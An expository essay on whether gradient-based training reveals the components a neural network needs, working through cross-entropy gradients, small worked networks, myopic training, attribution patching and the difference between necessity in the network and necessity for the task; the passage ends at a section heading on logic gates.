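# Does gradient-based training identify the parameters a neural network needs?

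## How a network is trained and what the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. People choose the form of the function and collect the data. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the parameters little by little until the function's outputs match the data well. Large networks have billions of parameters, usually too many for the data to determine uniquely, so many different settings work about equally well. Researchers who study the inside of a trained network still often describe what they find as the way to do the task, rather than one of many possible ways. Whether anything in the training procedure justifies that description is an open question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the people who design a training procedure specify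 how a model learns but not what it learns.

### Training on one next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and four possible next words, "all", "the", "your" and "that". Real models choose among many thousands of words and pieces of words, but four are enough to follow the arithmetic.

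The network first turns each word of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a table of weights W, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) writes this as σ(Wx + b). One common choice of σ, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and offsets are the parameters. Each number that comes out of a layer between the input and the output is the activation of a hidden unit, or neuron.

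Most current language models are transformers, which alternate such layers with attention. An attention head compares the word at the current position with the words up to that point, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to bring a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. A head working at "for" might carry over information about "thanks". Heads and layers add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the heads and layers have added, so it makes sense to ask what one component contributed. Here, "component" means any part of a network that a researcher can alter separately, such as a weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

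The network uses the final vector to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each word. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 produce the probabilities in Jurafsky and Martin's example.

| Next word | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Loss if this word is correct |
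|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.70 | 5.47 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 1.42 | 4.14 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| your | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.15 | 1.89 |
| that | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.52 |

The last column gives the cross-entropy, which training is meant to lower. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct word. If the training text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82, and it would approach zero as the probability of "all" approached one. The training loss is the average of this number over all the examples.

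Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the parameters in small steps. If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.0004, the loss changes at a rate of 0.4 per unit of that weight. This rate is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, or the weight's credit. The algorithm multiplies the rate by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the product from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.04. The algorithm updates all parameters this way at the same time, so the full step is w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where w is the list of all parameters, L is the loss, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the list of all the rates.

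Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and it gets all the rates from one forward run and one backward run of the network. Measuring the rates by nudging each weight separately would take a billion runs for a billion weights. In a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, the input x becomes h = w₁x and then the logit z = w₂h. The rate for w₁ is the rate at which the loss changes with z, times w₂, times x. The rate for an early weight therefore depends on the weights that come after it. If w₂ is zero, the rate for w₁ is also zero on that step, even if w₁ could affect the loss later in training.

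### More parameters than the data can fix

We can see overparameterisation by counting equations and unknowns. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights, and the data consist of one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correct answer of 4. This gives one equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, with two unknowns. The weight pairs (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all satisfy it, as does every other point on the line through them. On the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the model predicts 4, 2 and 0 with these three pairs. A second example would determine both weights if it gave an independent equation. With only the first example, gradient descent still stops at a point on the line, but which point depends on the starting weights.

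In a linear model with d weights, n independent examples leave d − n directions undetermined. This exact count doesn't hold for layers with nonlinear functions, but they still have spare capacity. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For a thousand images of 784 pixels, 2,784 parameters could therefore reproduce a thousand labels drawn at random. As Levine puts it, the settings that fit the training examples perfectly disagree wildly on other inputs. The count is less decisive for large language models, which may train on more words than they have parameters. Even then, no amount of data can fully determine the parameters, because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons together with their connections leaves the function unchanged.

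Cross-entropy loss can have no minimum, so "fitting the data" needs a definition other than minimizing the loss. Suppose a model with a single weight w must answer yes to the input +1 and no to the input −1, with a loss of log(1 + e⁻ʷ) on each. The loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5, and 0.000045 at w = 10. It keeps falling as w grows, so there is no best weight.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that a linear classifier's loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights when the data are separable, meaning that some setting classifies every example correctly. Moving the weights in the direction of such a setting lowers the loss on every example, from any starting point, so the slope in that direction is never zero. Under gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, the weights grow without limit, roughly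 as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss approaches zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that the weights also grow without limit, at any learning rate, under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

The training loss of a deep network also has no minimum. Once the network gives the correct answer the highest logit on every training example, multiplying the parameters of its last layer by 1.1 widens every gap between right and wrong logits, which lowers the loss. In natural text, the same prefix may continue with "all" in one document and "the" in another, so no network can give the correct word the highest logit every time, and the best achievable average loss is above zero. The loss still has no minimum, because a word that never follows the prefix in the training data should ideally get a probability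 of exactly zero, which finite logits cannot produce.

From here on, a fit is a parameter setting whose training loss is within a stated tolerance of the lowest value it can reach or get arbitrarily close to. In the one-weight example, a tolerance of 0.01 makes every w above about 4.6 a fit. Practice already works this way, since every training run stops at some point. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic gates and stopped when the mean squared loss, another measure of error, fell below 0.001 per gate. The tolerance also matters for the main question, because if removing a component leaves the loss within the tolerance, what remains is still a fit.

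### Circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Much of its vocabulary comes from a group then at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network and described circuits in it, which are small sets of internal features together with the weights that connect them. One circuit built curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, and they reported that they could work out the procedure from the weights. In language models, a circuit's parts are more often attention heads and layers. The standard test of a proposed circuit is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or the value it takes on a different input, and seeing what changes. Researchers can ablate one component to check whether performance suffers, or ablate everything outside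 the circuit. If the behaviour remains in the second case, the circuit is sufficient for it. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit as a separate network and counted the inputs on which its answer differed from the full network's.

### From credit to the mechanism

A mechanism is the procedure by which a network turns inputs into outputs, described apart from the particular numbers that encode it. An argument in four steps leads from the training procedure to the idea that each task has one mechanism waiting to be found:

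1. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so the gradient credits only what produces outputs.
2. What training credits and keeps is necessary in the network.
3. What is necessary in the network is necessary for the task.
4. So taking the trained network apart reveals the one mechanism the task calls for.

The word "necessary" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2, a component is necessary if removing it, with all other parameters fixed, raises the loss. In step 3, it is necessary if every fit of the same architecture contains it in some equivalent form.

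The first half of step 1 is close to a theorem. Cross-entropy compares the network's probabilities with the correct answers, so it depends on the parameters only through those probabilities. By the chain rule, a parameter that cannot change the output on any training example has a gradient of zero. For example, if the input to a neuron's ReLU is negative on every training example, the neuron's incoming weights have a gradient of zero. (Many training runs also use weight decay, an added penalty on the size of the weights, which does depend on the parameters directly.) The second half of the step assumes a little more, because it uses a rate of change under small nudges as a proxy for what a component does now.

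Step 2 relies on the idea that training builds up a network's mechanisms through many small changes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write that gradient descent "iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector". Gradient descent makes each change because it is expected to lower the loss, so undoing the changes should raise it. Weight decay supports this view because it steadily shrinks any weight that does nothing for the loss, so a weight that is still large at the end of training seems to be useful. Pruning studies count against this view. Méloux and colleagues cite several as evidence that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections is critical to its final performance. A defender of step 2 can answer that the rest is left over from the random starting point, and that training never selected it for lowering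 the loss. Experiments can test that answer, and it may be wrong.

Step 3 is false as a claim about individual weights, as the two-weight model shows. At the setting (2, 1), deleting the second weight changes the prediction from 4 to 2, but the setting (4, 0) fits the data without a second weight. The step therefore has to be about mechanisms, and that version has some support because tasks do constrain what a network must compute. For example, a network without a hidden layer cannot compute the logic gate XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so every network that computes XOR must compute something between input and output. But different mechanisms can meet this requirement. One network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another could check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first",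 and accept either.

Step 3 is appealing mostly because networks that different people trained separately resemble each other. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called speculative. Barez and colleagues describe a later and stronger hypothesis that models trained on similar tasks often approximate a canonical form determined by the task. They judge the evidence to be better for recurring algorithms and circuits than for matching internal representations, where recent work has found the measured similarities fragile.

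If step 3 holds for every fit, all fits share one mechanism, so studying any one of them is enough. Step 4 also requires that analyzing a single network give only one result, so that two careful researchers using the same tests could not find incompatible circuits.

Interpretability researchers have seldom stated this assumption. Méloux and colleagues found no explicit statement of it in the literature on circuits, but they did find many phrases that suggest it, such as "discover the circuit" and "the curve circuit". The definite article is weak evidence by itself, since it may be shorthand for the circuit that the researchers happened to find. But the assumption also fits the aims of the field. Braun and colleagues describe the field's ultimate goal as mapping the parameters of networks to algorithms that people can understand, and such a map would be less useful if many algorithms fitted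 equally well. Méloux and colleagues add a psychological reason, that people prefer a single coherent explanation and find several incompatible ones unsettling.

The question also matters in practice, because two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any in the training data. Levine argues that predicting such behaviour requires knowing which algorithm training found. For that purpose, a list of candidate algorithms is much less useful than knowing the one the network actually uses. Researchers in the field have also begun to urge caution. Braun and colleagues note that different parameters may give the same behaviour, and Barez and colleagues warn that a computation identified inside a model may be just one of several that jointly produce its behaviour.

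## What the cross-entropy gradient credits

The argument from training to mechanism began with the claim that the gradient credits only what produces a network's outputs. The claim is weak because it treats credit, which is a rate of change, as a measure of contribution, which is what a component adds to the output now. Credit and contribution can differ in a network with only three units. In trained language models they differ so much that researchers who use gradients to search for important components miss some of them.

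### From the logits back to the weights

Take one training example, and let z_k be the logit of word k, p_k its predicted probability and y the correct word. With the softmax written out, the loss −log p_y equals

L = −z_y + log(Σ_j e^(z_j)).

Raising z_k changes the second term at the rate e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which is p_k. The first term contains only the correct word's logit, and it changes at a rate of −1 as that logit rises. So the gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the target:

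∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k,

where t_k is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. In the example "So long and thanks for", the network gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the four gradients are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Raising the logit of "all" lowers the loss. Raising any other logit increases it, and the increase is fastest for "the", the strongest rival.

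Now suppose the prefix occurs a hundred times in the training data, followed by "all" 44 times, "the" 33 times, "your" 15 times and "that" 8 times, and the network's predicted probabilities match these frequencies. The gradient at the logit of "all" is −0.56 on 44 of the examples and 0.44 on the other 56, which averages to zero. The gradients at the other three logits also average to zero, although each example still has a nonzero gradient. Wherever plain gradient descent converges, the average credit of every parameter is zero or close to it, even for parameters the network needs, so credit at the end of training is a poor way to rank a network's parts.

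The chain rule carries the gradient from the logits to everything before them. A language model computes the logit of word k as the dot product of its final vector h and an output vector u_k for that word. The gradient for u_k is therefore (p_k − t_k)h, and the gradient at h is Σ_k (p_k − t_k)u_k. A small step against this gradient moves h towards the output vector of the correct word and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The heads and layers all add their outputs to the residual stream, so each receives the gradient at h directly, apart from the rescaling step, plus any gradient that comes back through later components that read its output.

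In a layer that computes σ(Wx + b), let s_i be the value of neuron i before the nonlinear function and a_i its value afterwards. The credit of the weight from input j to neuron i is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂a_i) · σ′(s_i) · x_j.

The cross-entropy gradient for a weight on a neuron's input is the product of the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron's output, the slope of the nonlinear function and the size of the input. If any of the three is zero, the weight gets no credit. The formula does not include the amount that the neuron currently adds to the answer.

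### Three units and one answer

A very small network illustrates the difference. It chooses between two answers, and z is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)). The input is always 1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight w and an output weight v, so it outputs max(0, w) and adds v · max(0, w) to z. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z). Its size, which we can call the error factor, is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer.

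Unit A has w = 2 and v = 1, unit B has w = 1 and v = 0, and unit C has w = −1 and v = 1. Only A contributes to z, so z = 2. The error factor is 0.119 and the loss is 0.127.

| Unit | Output | Contribution to z | Credit of w | Credit of v | Rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −0.119 | −0.238 | 0.566 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.119 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing B doesn't change the output, because its output weight v is zero. But v still has a gradient of −0.119, as large as the gradient of A's incoming weight, because raising v would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step raises v to 0.012, and B starts to contribute a little. Training brings new parts into use this way, which it couldn't do if the gradient credited only parts that already contributed to the output.

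C contributes nothing either and receives no credit, but it could be useful. If its w were 1 instead of −1, z would be 3 and the loss would fall to 0.049. The gradient doesn't reflect this, because moving w from −1 to −0.999 leaves max(0, w) at zero. A zero gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the current setting, not what the unit could do at other settings.

The contribution column measures contributions relative to an output of zero. Relative to an output of 1, A's contribution would be 1. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its input features and argue that every such score depends on the chosen point of comparison. They also warn against reading gradient-based scores as causal effects, meaning the results of an intervention. Removal is an intervention, but it also requires stating what replaces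 the removed part.

Suppose training raises A's incoming weight to 6. A now makes the network almost certain of the right answer, so the error factor falls to 0.0025. The credit of A's incoming weight shrinks with it, from −0.119 to −0.0025, a factor of about 48, an effect called saturation. But removing A would now raise the loss by 0.691 instead of 0.566, so the network depends on A slightly more than before. The credit of B's output weight shrinks by the same factor, although B still contributes nothing. When one feature reduces the credit of others in this way, the effect is called gradient starvation.

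A small gradient doesn't always mean the answer is right. Attention scores pass through a softmax too, and a softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one position barely changes when the scores change. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proves this for one setting of the weights in a transformer that predicts more than one step ahead. As the scale γ of the attention scores grows, one part of the loss grows in proportion to γ, because the network outputs the wrong item. But the gradient of that part shrinks like e^(−γ), because every path back to the weights passes through at least one such softmax.

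The other weights along a path can also distort a comparison of credits. Suppose the network computes z = w₂w₁, with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.5. As before, z = 2 and the error factor is 0.119. The credit of w₁ is −0.119 × 0.5 = −0.060, and the credit of w₂ is −0.119 × 4 = −0.477. The credit of w₂ is eight times that of w₁, but setting either weight to zero makes z zero and raises the loss by the same 0.566. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ would change both credits without changing the output, so a ranking of weights by gradient depends partly on how the product is split between them. If both weights were zero, neither would receive any credit, although raising them together would lower the loss.

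### Credit from later words

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. In "So long and thanks for all", the vector at "thanks" helps to predict "for". An attention head at "for" may also read that vector to help predict "all", so the loss on "all" can depend on what the network computed one position earlier.

To see where the credit comes from, imagine that every position i had its own copy of the weights, θ_i, and write ℓ_j for the loss at position j. Apart from averaging, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum

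∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j.

Terms with j = i credit the computation at position i for the prediction made there, and terms with j > i credit it for later predictions. With five positions, there are 5 terms with j = i and 10 with j > i. The gradient therefore credits more than what produces the current output, if that output is the prediction of the next word, but it credits only computation that can affect some prediction in the training text.

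*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests whether the extra terms matter. A network's vectors at one position carry information about words further ahead, and the paper offers two possible explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. Under breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help later. To distinguish the two, Wu, Morris and Levine trained some networks in the ordinary way and others "myopically", with no gradient flowing from the loss at one position to the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic network can still read its earlier vectors, but training no longer shapes them for later use. The difference in loss between the two kinds of network, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching lowers the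 loss.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads 64 random numbers, and at each position it must return either the current number x or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) when x arrives does not help at that position, but it saves the network from computing ten sines at once later. The ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute the sines in advance. After their first layer, the vectors contained sin(10x) for the current number and for no earlier one. At p = 0.3 their error, divided by p, was 0.0030, against 1.03 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. At p = 0.01 there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. The ordinary network still computed it, and its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one.

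On natural text the result was much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28, myopic training reached 3.40, and a network that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of looking back, though nothing in its training had rewarded earlier positions for being useful later. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. A network that read the frozen vectors of an ordinary network, and was trained only to predict the next word, reached 3.26. This is only 0.02 better than ordinary training, which therefore seems to give up very little in predicting the next word to help with later ones.

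In ordinary training, losses at later positions send credit to earlier ones. If a network trained without this credit does almost as well, most of what the credit builds is dispensable once training can find an alternative. Wu and colleagues caution that little can be inferred from a small gap about any specific model, which may pre-cache even where it doesn't need to. They also found that the gap grows with model size in Pythia, a family of public language models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs began from checkpoints produced by ordinary training, so they don't cleanly compare the two methods from scratch.

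Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied individual features in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* and found another source of credit. The network uses the same weights at every position, so when training builds in a feature that is useful at one position, the network computes it at other positions too. They call this circuit sharing. It can produce a feature at a position where it doesn't help the prediction and is not used at any later position.

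Their method splits each training step into a part that comes from predicting the next word, a part that comes from predicting later words through the feature in question, and a shared part that bypasses the feature. They train a network, train it again with the same seed and data order, and add up how far each part moves the feature towards its final form. One of their networks predicted legal moves in the board game Othello. Such networks are known to represent the state of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the influence of the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The interval for later predictions was 0.55 to 3.05, and for the shared part 2.93 to 9.91. The network had still learned these squares, though less well than the useful ones, and mostly as a by-product of weight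 updates that bypassed the features representing them.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on children's stories and found a large myopia gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training against 2.53 for ordinary training. Simple syntax (parts of speech and grammatical roles) was about as easy to read from the vectors of either kind of network. So large a gap in tiny models is hard to reconcile with the finding that the gap grows with model size. The data differ, and the methods may too. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before the weights that prepare a vector for attention, so later losses still train those weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after them, which is more restrictive and may account for some of the 0.76 difference in loss.

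Rofin and colleagues had only the finished network for a larger model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next word with the effect on later words. The features that mattered most for later words were less aligned with the directions that best predict upcoming words, which again favours breadcrumbs. Features that had a much larger effect on one than on the other tended to concern code and other formal text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models trained to predict the next word can prepare for later ones when the task requires it, and that on other tasks the dependence fades quickly.

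If the two kinds of credit pull the same vectors in different directions, giving each kind its own vector should lower the loss. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) inserts an extra step after each word, so that one vector stores information for later positions and another makes the prediction. The loss fell at all five model sizes tested. At 1.7 billion parameters, it fell from 2.458 to 2.390. Most of that gain came from the extra computation, since a control with the same extra step but no separation reached 2.410. The separation accounts for the remaining 0.020.

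Monea and colleagues also measured the gradient that each position receives from losses up to 512 steps ahead. At every distance, the storing vectors in their design received more of this gradient than a standard transformer's vectors did. They did not take this as proof that the network uses what it stores, so they restricted the trained network to the stored vectors of the last 64 positions. Its loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's, which established a contribution that the gradient alone could not.

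### Parameters that move without credit

Even a correct account of the current gradient would not fully explain how training changes a network. Most training runs use momentum, which replaces the gradient in each update with a running average. A common choice keeps 90 per cent of the old average and adds 10 per cent of the new gradient. If a weight's gradient has been constant for a long time and then drops to zero, the weight moves a further distance equal to nine of its earlier steps before it stops. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, also divides the average by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves about as fast as one with a steady gradient of 1. Rofin and colleagues had to keep a separate running average for each part of the gradient, because the raw gradients would not have added up to the steps that the optimiser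 took.

Weight decay shrinks a parameter even when its gradient is zero. Monea and colleagues used a decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, so each step at the peak shrinks a weight by 0.006 per cent. A run on 20 billion tokens takes about 50,000 steps, enough to shrink a weight that never gets a gradient to about 6 per cent of its starting size. A weight that survives decay settles where the gradient offsets the decay, so moving it slightly towards zero must raise the loss. But deleting the weight is a much larger change, so its survival is only limited evidence that the network needs it.

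An older method, Loss Change Allocation (LCA; Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), measures how much each parameter's movement contributes to the change in loss. It multiplies the parameter's movement in a training step by its gradient on the whole training set. If the gradient is 0.4 and the weight moves by −0.04, the weight's share of the change in loss is −0.016. A weight has "helped" if its share is negative and "hurt" if it is positive. With some extra gradient evaluations to allow for curvature, the shares add up to the actual change in loss.

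Across small image classifiers and two optimisers, the average share of parameters that helped in a training step ranged from 50.2 to 57.8 per cent, excluding parameters with no effect. Individual weights helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the rest, so there was no stable group of helpful ones. Lan and colleagues mention three possible reasons for a harmful movement: a small batch whose gradient differs from that of the full data, momentum, and steps that are too long for a curved loss. Momentum can't be the main reason, at least in their simplest network, because the share of helpful parameters was higher with it (57.8 per cent) than without it (53.7 per cent).

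In a 20-layer image classifier, changes to the first and last layers raised the training loss on balance over the course of training, and this held across ten runs. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values did not improve the result, because the other layers then helped less. Freezing the last layer did lower the final training loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that these two layers lag slightly behind the rest, so their corrections come late.

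These networks were small and trained without weight decay, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a modern language model. But they are evidence against the idea that undoing any of the changes made in training would raise the loss. The loss fell in these networks because the parameter movements that lowered it slightly outweighed the many that raised it.

### Estimating removal from gradients

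Researchers who study trained networks know that credit and contribution differ, and they seldom use the raw gradient to measure importance. They would prefer to replace each component's value with its value on a different input, a method called activation patching, but that takes one run of the network per component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model, so testing each one this way is infeasible.

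Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. If a component outputs a on the original input and a′ on the other one, and M is the measure of behaviour, the estimated effect of the replacement is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

Multiplying by the change in output removes one of the errors in the three-unit example. B's estimated effect is now zero, which is correct because the loss doesn't depend on B's output while v is zero. But the estimate is still too low when A is saturated. When A's incoming weight is 2, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.238 for replacing A's output with zero, and the actual increase is 0.566. When the weight is 6, the formula gives 0.015 and the actual increase is 0.691. The formula underestimates the increase because it uses the slope of the loss at A's current output, which is nearly flat, while the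 loss rises more steeply as the output moves towards zero.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, checked the estimates for the connections in a four-layer transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates correlated weakly with the effects measured by real activation patching. A straight line through the estimates accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27), and its slope was 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. The curve bent the opposite way from the one in the three-unit example, so no fixed correction factor works for both.

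The estimates were still useful. Syed and colleagues ranked connections by them and recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Averaged over three tasks, this ranking did better than a slower method built on real patching. A ranking can succeed with badly scaled scores as long as the important connections mostly score higher than the rest. Syed and colleagues also point out that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. The estimates fail completely if M measures how far the output departs from the network's own normal output. This distance is zero before any replacement and cannot go lower, so its gradient is zero for every component, and every component appears useless.

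Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching scores too low and found two common causes, one of which is saturated attention. If a head chooses between two positions and scores one higher than the other by 6, it gives the preferred position a weight of 0.998. If a second input changes that difference to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient-based estimate of the fall is only 0.03. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after, which removed many of the worst errors in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

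The other cause is cancellation. A component may affect the output directly by 1.0 and through later layers by −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the straight-line estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, an error of about a tenth, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. Effects that cancel across a set of paths can still appear when some of those paths are blocked. Components that can substitute for each other cause a separate problem, which affects both gradients and removal.

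*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the true effect of changing a component's output by δ into the gradient estimate and its error, which consists of a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder. H is the table of second derivatives of M, and one additional backward run gives the curvature term without computing all of H. Earlier corrections had used only the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, with almost no correlation between the two. Unit A is an extreme case because a ReLU that is switched on has no curvature, and all of the error comes from the loss function after it.

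For unit A, the correction raises the estimate from 0.238 to 0.448 when the incoming weight is 2, where the true effect is 0.566. When the weight is 6, it raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, while the true effect is 0.691. For changes this large, Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into several smaller steps and correct each in turn. Using five steps raises the estimate for A to 0.63.

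They tested the correction on language models with up to 9 billion parameters, using three tasks. In IOI, the model must name the person who receives something. In Greater-Than, it must complete a span of years with a later year. In the third task, it must recall a fact. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

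| Network and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41 | 0.62 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works very well in some cases, but in Pythia-410M a single correction more than doubled the error because the replacement was too large for a second-order estimate. Five steps brought the error only slightly below the original. On factual recall, the estimates stayed bad with every method. The error was about half the range for the components that matter most, which is too large to tell how much each one contributes.

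Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. For attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to choose candidate components and then testing those candidates by real patching. The tests remove components that the gradient overestimates, but they can't recover one that it underestimates so much that it isn't chosen. Zhang and Wang give an example from the name task in GPT-2. An attention head known for detecting repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect, but the gradient underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The known circuit has twenty heads,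 and a researcher who tested only the twenty with the highest gradient scores would have missed this one.

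## What makes a component necessary

A researcher can remove each component in turn and measure the loss directly, without relying on gradient estimates. The results still don't show which components the network needs, because "need" can mean three things here, and removing components one at a time tests only one of them.

A component is necessary in the network if removing it, with the rest fixed, raises the loss. It is necessary for the task if every fit contains it in some equivalent form. The argument from training to mechanism used both of these meanings. In a third, intermediate sense, a component is necessary after retraining if the loss stays higher even when gradient descent retrains the remaining parameters. A very small network is enough to show that the three meanings differ.

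### Two units that do the same work

The earlier network that chooses between two answers now has two identical hidden units. Each outputs 3 and has an output weight of 1, so each adds 3 to z, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)).

| Units present | z | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
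| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Suppose a network counts as a fit only if its loss is below 0.01. The network meets this threshold with both units but not with only one, so each unit is necessary in the network. If we remove one unit and train only the other's output weight, with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls back below 0.01 after about 90 steps, so neither unit is necessary after retraining. Neither is necessary for the task either, since a single unit that adds 6 gives the same output as two units that add 3 each. A unit can therefore be necessary in the network without being necessary after retraining or for the task.

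If the tolerance is 0.05, the network with one unit is also a fit, so neither unit is necessary even in the network. Every fit still needs at least one active unit to push z above 2.97, so the function the two units share is necessary for the task. Testing the units separately would miss this, because removing either one raises the loss by only 0.046. Removing both raises it by 0.691, compared with 0.092 for the two separate removals added together, and leaves the output no better than a coin toss.

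If retraining can't make up for a removed component, that doesn't prove the task requires it either, because gradient descent may fail to find a fit that exists. Suppose unit A takes one input feature and unit C takes another, and both features equal 1 on every training example. A adds 6 to z. C has an incoming weight of −1, so it outputs zero and, like the inactive unit in the earlier example, gets no gradient. If a researcher removes A, z falls to zero and retraining never lowers the loss. But raising C's incoming weight to 6 would fit the data without A, using a different feature. The result of a retraining test therefore depends on where retraining starts and how long it lasts.

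The two identical units also count against step 2 of the argument, that what training credits and keeps is necessary in the network. If they start with equal weights, they receive equal gradients at every step, so training strengthens both to lower the loss. A defender of step 2 therefore can't dismiss one of them as a leftover from the random starting point. In the finished network, each unit's output weight has a credit of −0.0074.

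Weight decay doesn't remove the duplicate. In plain gradient descent, it acts as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A unit that adds an amount c to z keeps this sum smallest when its incoming and output weights are both √c, which makes the sum 2c. Two units that add 3 each therefore have a total of 12, the same as one unit that adds 6.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

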